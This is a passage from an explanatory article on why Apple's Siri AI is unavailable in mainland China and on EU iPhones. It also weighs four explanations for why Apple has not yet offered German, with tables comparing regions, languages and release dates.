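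From December, they can also choose Traditional Chinese. A Mandarin speaker from Singapore should be able to talk to Siri in Taiwanese Mandarin, and many readers of Simplified characters can read Traditional ones with some practice. The device language has to match Siri's, so the menus will also switch to Traditional Chinese.

Vocabulary may cause some trouble. *土豆*, for example, means potatoes in mainland China but can mean peanuts in Taiwan. This doesn't matter if Siri only copies the word onto a shopping list, but if it looks for a recipe, the user may get the wrong one.

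These options are the same in all three places, provided the user bought the device outside mainland China. 爱范儿 reports that a device gets the mainland set of features if any one of these conditions applies:

- the user bought it in mainland China;
- the user is in mainland China and has an Apple Account from there;
- the user is in mainland China and has not signed in to an Apple Account.

The first condition can affect people long after they have moved away. In *Apple Intelligence on Devices Purchased in China, Used Abroad* (2025), a thread on Apple's user forum, the owner of a MacBook Air bought in mainland China reported that Apple Intelligence was still missing after they moved to Singapore and changed the region of both the computer and the account. Another user replied that the restriction was in the hardware.

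The table applies these rules to people with a compatible iPhone.

| iPhone bought in | Apple Account from | User is in | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore | Singapore | Yes, but not in Simplified Chinese |
| Mainland China | Singapore | Singapore | No |
| Hong Kong | Hong Kong | Shenzhen, on a visit | Probably |
| United States | Mainland China | Shanghai | No |
| United States | Mainland China | New York, on a visit | Unclear |

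The visitor from Hong Kong meets none of the three conditions, and Apple says its AI features keep working when people travel. The last case is unclear because 爱范儿 also says users of the mainland version keep it when they go abroad. Apple's stated rule for phones bought elsewhere is narrower, switching Apple Intelligence off only while both the user and the account are in mainland China. Apple wrote this before the mainland launch and may have changed the rule since.

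### How this differs from the EU block

Hüber told German readers in *Qwen-Chatbot* that Siri AI would be missing in China "as in the EU". The result is the same for iPhone owners, but Chinese and EU rules work differently.

| | Mainland China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules require | Approval of the service and its models | Equal access for rival assistants |
| Whom they cover | Providers of generative AI to the public | Designated gatekeepers, for designated systems |
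| Siri AI on a Mac | No | Yes, in a supported language |
| Does it matter where the user bought the device? | Yes | Apparently not |

In China, Apple has to convince the authorities that its own service is acceptable, but they do not ask Apple to give other assistants the same abilities as Siri. Alibaba got its place on the iPhone through a deal with Apple, and its competitors have no right to the same treatment.

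Apple could end the block on Siri AI in the EU without anyone's approval, by accepting the Commission's terms or risking a fine. In China, it has to wait for a decision.

Progress in the EU does little for a launch in China, and vice versa. A safe way to let rivals read messages on an iPhone would not get a model through China's content tests, and a filing in Beijing would not satisfy the European Commission.

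Apple Intelligence appeared on the Chinese regulator's public list about five months before its planned launch, and the filing numbers appeared in the public iPhone licence records more than two months before. If Siri AI goes through the same process, similar entries for Apple's server models, or for a Chinese replacement, may be the first sign that it is coming to China.

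## German and the explanations for its absence

German outlets noticed at once that the October update had left out their language, again without a date. On 27 October, Nicolas called this a major limitation for users in Germany, since many other Apple Intelligence features had worked in German for some time. *Deutsch ist nicht dabei* (2026), published on the technology site mobiFlip, reported the same gap that morning and accused Apple of fighting the EU at its customers' expense. mobiFlip asked why Apple didn't launch Siri AI without the features that cause trouble with the EU, as it said Google does. It also suggested that Apple has no problem with China's stricter rules. That is wrong for Siri AI, which Apple withholds in China on every device.

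German speakers got much of the rest of Apple's AI in September. *Apple kündigt die „nächste Generation von Apple Intelligence“ an* (Schwuchow, 2026) listed the features that had arrived in Germany with iOS 27, including better photo editing, suggested replies in Mail, and calendar entries and shortcuts created from the user's descriptions. Siri AI appeared only in the small print of Apple's German press release.

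Rechsteiner found that Siri AI understands typed German and now answers in German too. A user in Zurich whose iPhone is set to English can therefore type a question in German and get a German reply.

### A headline that confused language with region

On 9 September, the day Apple named its October languages, Schwuchow (2026) announced in the headline of *Deutschland ist nicht dabei* that Siri AI was coming to the EU in October. Schwuchow inferred from the new languages, which included French, Portuguese and Spanish, that it would launch in three EU countries, presumably France, Portugal and Spain.

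But Apple had announced languages, not countries. By the same logic, the English release on 14 September would have brought Siri AI to iPhones in Ireland, and it didn't. The headline was also wrong about Macs, because Mac owners throughout the EU could use Siri AI from September with their computers set to English.

By late October, mobiFlip had corrected the mistake but slightly overstated the restriction, writing that Siri AI would support the new languages but not be available in the EU. That is true of iPhones, iPads and watches, but not of Macs.

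Language support was already being confused with country availability in September 2024. That month, MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Available in These Additional 7 Languages Next Year* (2024) reported that Apple Intelligence would gain German. Apple was still withholding Apple Intelligence from iPhones in the EU at the time, and one reader asked in the comments whether the article was about languages or countries.

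### How Apple Intelligence reached Germany in 2025

That earlier launch is the closest precedent for Siri AI in German. Apple had said German would come first and access for EU iPhones later, but it released both on the same day.

| Date | German in Apple Intelligence | Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Promised for 2025 | Not available |
| Late 2024 | Still promised for 2025 | Promised |
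| 21 February 2025 | Developers can test it; release due in April | Release due in April |
| 31 March 2025 | Released | Released |

In September, Apple promised support for German, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Vietnamese and two regional versions of English, according to a TechCrunch report that Cassinelli quotes in *Apple Intelligence will support German, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, and Vietnamese in 2025*. Apple had already promised Chinese, French, Japanese and Spanish. In February, Apple (2025) announced eight languages and EU access together. It released them on March 31 with iOS 18.4 and iPadOS 18.4 (Apple, 2025).

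For an iPhone owner in Munich, the spring update brought both access to Apple Intelligence and support for German. Apple described EU access as new only on the iPhone and iPad. Macs in the EU could already run Apple Intelligence in English, so for their owners the update added only German.

The shared date does not prove that German had been waiting for the EU release. The same update brought Japanese and Korean, which have no connection with EU law. The EU release may even have been waiting for German. A commentary in Tsai's *Apple Intelligence Available in EU* doubted that regulators had delayed Apple Intelligence in Europe, since Apple also seemed to need the time to train its models on European languages.

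The clearest difference from 2026 is that Apple promised German in 2024, more than six months before the release and while the EU block was in force. The block was therefore not enough to keep Apple from announcing the language. In 2026, Apple has promised four other languages but given no date for German, and the list of AI news it had published by 13 November includes no headline about German.

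### mobiFlip's forecast of March 2027

In November, mobiFlip's *Apple* (2026) used this precedent to guess when Siri AI might reach Germany. Apple Intelligence arrived there with iOS 18.4, so Schwuchow expects Apple to end Siri AI's beta period and launch it in the EU with the equivalent update. That update would come out in March 2027 as iOS 27.5 instead of 27.4, because Apple more or less skipped 27.1.

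Schwuchow rules out 2026 because German is not among the languages in iOS 27.3, which should be the last big update of the year. Apple could still confirm a 2027 launch before the end of December, as it did with Apple Intelligence in 2024. Schwuchow expects Germany to get only a beta even in March, with the finished version following when people are already talking about iOS 28.

The forecast is reasonable but rests on a single case. For it to come true, the EU block must also end and German must be added by March, and Apple has announced neither. mobiFlip cites reports of optimism at Apple about an end to the block, but gives no separate evidence that German will be added.

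In 2025, developers could test German 38 days before its release. If Apple kept to that interval and released German on 31 March 2027, it would appear in a beta around 21 February.

### Which languages are left

Apple Intelligence started in English and added its other languages in two large batches. The following are the languages from those batches that Siri AI does not support and will not support by the end of the year.

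| Update | Languages added to Apple Intelligence | Already in Siri AI | Promised for 2026 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 18.4, March 2025 | French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese (Brazil), Simplified Chinese, Spanish | French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish | None | German, Italian, Simplified Chinese |
| iOS 26.1, November 2025 | Danish, Dutch, Norwegian, Portuguese (Portugal), Swedish, Traditional Chinese, Turkish, Vietnamese | Portuguese, though perhaps not the European variety | Norwegian, Traditional Chinese, Turkish, Vietnamese | Danish, Dutch, Swedish |

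The first row comes from Apple's release and the second from 9to5Mac. With Portuguese counted once, the two rows and English make up the sixteen languages on Apple's current support page.

Apple withholds Siri AI from most iPhones used by speakers of the six remaining languages. Most speakers of German, Italian, Dutch, Danish and Swedish live in the EU, and most readers of Simplified Chinese live in mainland China. The nine other languages besides English all have many speakers in places where Apple does not block Siri AI, such as Brazil for Portuguese or Turkey for Turkish. French is the least clear case because France is in the EU, but people also use the language in Canada, Switzerland and much of Africa.

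This pattern is unlikely to be chance. There are 5,005 ways to pick six languages out of fifteen, and only one gives exactly these six. If French counts as a seventh language of the blocked regions, seven of the 5,005 selections would fit, or one in 715. The calculation makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is, because people noticed the rule only after seeing the list, and Apple doesn't pick languages at random anyway.

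The Scandinavian languages are a better test because they are closely related and joined Apple Intelligence in the same update. Apple has promised Siri AI in Norwegian but not in Swedish or Danish, even though Sweden has almost twice as many people as Norway and Denmark has slightly more than Norway. The obvious difference is that Norway, unlike Sweden and Denmark, is not in the EU.

The pattern makes it likely that the EU block is related to the absence of German, but it could be related in more than one way. Apple has not given a reason, so all four explanations below are inferences.

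### Few usable devices

Two readers of the ifun.de article by Nicolas summed up the central argument. One predicted that German would come only after the EU block ended, because every language released so far is also spoken outside the EU. The other replied that German is spoken outside the EU too.

The first reader suggests that Apple puts off work on languages in which few people could use Siri AI. A German version would not give iPhone owners in Germany or Austria access to it today, whereas a Turkish version helps people all over Turkey. This would explain all six missing languages, including Simplified Chinese.

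Switzerland is the main difficulty with attributing German's absence to the EU block. Rechsteiner points out that about 25 times as many people speak German as Norwegian. The EU block removes most of that advantage on the iPhone, but Apple offers Siri AI on iPhones in German-speaking Switzerland, which has roughly five and a half million people, about as many as Norway. On a simple count of people with access, German should be level with Norwegian.

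German should have more potential users than Norwegian once Macs in the EU are counted. Apple does not publish how many people in Germany and Austria own a compatible Mac, but even one in twenty would add more than four million potential users. The number of usable devices alone therefore cannot explain why Norwegian comes first.

The explanation is more plausible if Apple cares about launching a language well in its main market. A German launch now would be confusing to advertise, because most German iPhone owners who tried to turn on Siri AI would be unable to. Apple may prefer to wait until German works on the phones of most people who speak it. It did accept a similarly awkward launch for French, which works on Macs in France but not on iPhones. However, the French launch also served Canadian users.

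Apple has also offered German in a feature it was blocking in the EU. A post on the MacRumors forum quotes an Apple page on Live Translation with AirPods, which translates what another person says into the user's ear. The supported languages included German, although the feature did not work for people in the EU with an EU account. This is only a partial counterexample, because an American visiting Berlin needs a translator that understands German, whereas an assistant in German is mostly useful to people who speak the language.

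Simplified Chinese is a stronger counterexample, because Apple added it to Apple Intelligence long before any launch in mainland China. Apple may have become more selective since then, or adding a language may take more work for an assistant that has to act inside apps.

### Unfinished language work

German might be missing because Siri AI doesn't handle it well enough yet. Typed questions and written answers test only part of the assistant, and Apple could still be unhappy with how it recognizes spoken German or carries out German requests in apps. The earlier comparison of languages gave little reason to think German is unusually hard, but poor performance in one of these areas would be enough to delay support for it.

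Apple's other speech features point against this. The table uses the language lists on the support page from Apple.

| Feature | German | Italian | Traditional Chinese | Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Translation in phone and FaceTime calls | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Live Translation with AirPods | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voicemail summaries | Yes | No | Yes | No |
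| Summaries of recordings in Notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All four features depend on understanding recorded or live speech. German has all four, while three of the four languages Apple promised ahead of it have none. Apple had evidently finished more speech technology in German than in Norwegian or Turkish when it chose its December languages. The table does not show that Siri AI is ready in German, though, because understanding a voicemail is easier than acting on a request.

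The EU block could also be slowing work on the language. Most companies that write apps for German speakers are presumably in Germany or Austria, where they cannot test Siri AI on iPhones, so fewer apps would have been tested with a German version at launch. Apple would also lose most of the German-speaking volunteers who normally find faults in public betas. It could instead rely on Swiss testers, Macs and its own staff, but testing German this way would be harder than testing Norwegian, which it can do on iPhones throughout Norway.

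In that case the work would be unfinished because of the block, and the first two explanations would both be partly right. This explanation would also fit the split between Norwegian and both Danish and Swedish, which a purely technical explanation does not.

### Limited server capacity

The daily usage limits show that Apple wants to keep down the load on its servers. According to Apple's support page, the limits can also vary with "system demand".

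A server shortage is a weak explanation for the absence of German in particular, though it might explain why a company adds languages slowly. While the EU block lasts, German would bring in relatively few people, whereas Turkish and Vietnamese open Siri AI to users in two countries with a combined population of more than 180 million. If Apple were choosing languages to limit server load, German, Danish and Swedish would be among the safest to add now. Some of the people who would use the German version also add to that load already, because they use Siri AI with their devices set to English or French.

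Capacity could matter much more once the block ends, because the EU has about 450 million people and Apple might have to give their iPhones access in stages. Limited capacity would plausibly explain a slow European launch in 2027, but not the choice of languages in 2026.

### Pressure on Brussels

Apple might also be holding German back to make the European Commission more willing to compromise. Rechsteiner writes that many people blame the dispute with the EU for the missing languages. Germany is the EU's most populous country, and Apple has been quick to tell its customers that regulators are to blame for the block. In its June statement, Apple said the regulators had failed to acknowledge "clear dangers to EU users".

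Withholding German would be an odd way to add to that pressure. The missing German version does not yet affect iPhone owners in Germany, who cannot use Siri AI anyway. It does affect Mac owners in Germany and Austria, and the Swiss, whose government has no vote in the EU. Apple also released French and Spanish in October, giving Mac owners in two other large EU countries what it would be withholding from Germans.

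Apple has not publicly linked the absence of German to the EU block, either. In the passages Tsai quotes from the October notice, Apple mentions the new languages and the EU block separately. Customers can only put pressure on Brussels over a missing language if they think Brussels caused it. Many do, but they seem to have reached that view without Apple's help.

Pressure on Brussels can't explain Simplified Chinese, which could have its own reason, but an explanation that covers all six languages is preferable. Of the four explanations, a plan to launch German together with access for EU iPhones fits the evidence best, possibly combined with work that the block has slowed. Deliberate pressure is possible but has the least direct evidence.

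### What would tell the explanations apart

The order in which Apple adds German and lifts the EU block would settle a good deal.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Few usable devices | German, Italian, Dutch, Danish and Swedish all arrive around the end of the block | German arrives while the block is still in force |
| Unfinished language work | The block ends, but German stays missing for months | A good German version arrives the day the block ends |
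| Limited server capacity | Apple adds servers or relaxes its daily limits, and German follows soon after | Apple adds another language with many new users first |
| Pressure on Brussels | Internal documents show that Apple held back a finished German version as leverage | Apple releases German without any agreement |

The first and last explanations are the hardest to tell apart because both predict that German will arrive when the dispute ends. A sudden release would not settle the question, since Apple could have finished German early to bargain with it or to have it ready for a joint launch. Only evidence of Apple's intentions, such as internal emails or staff testimony, would show which explanation is right.

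If German appeared in the first beta of the next update while Apple was still blocking iPhones in the EU, both of those explanations would become much less plausible, and unfinished work would be the most likely reason for the wait. If Danish or Dutch appeared in that beta without German, the number of usable devices would be an especially poor explanation, because German has far more potential users in Switzerland and on EU Macs than either language.
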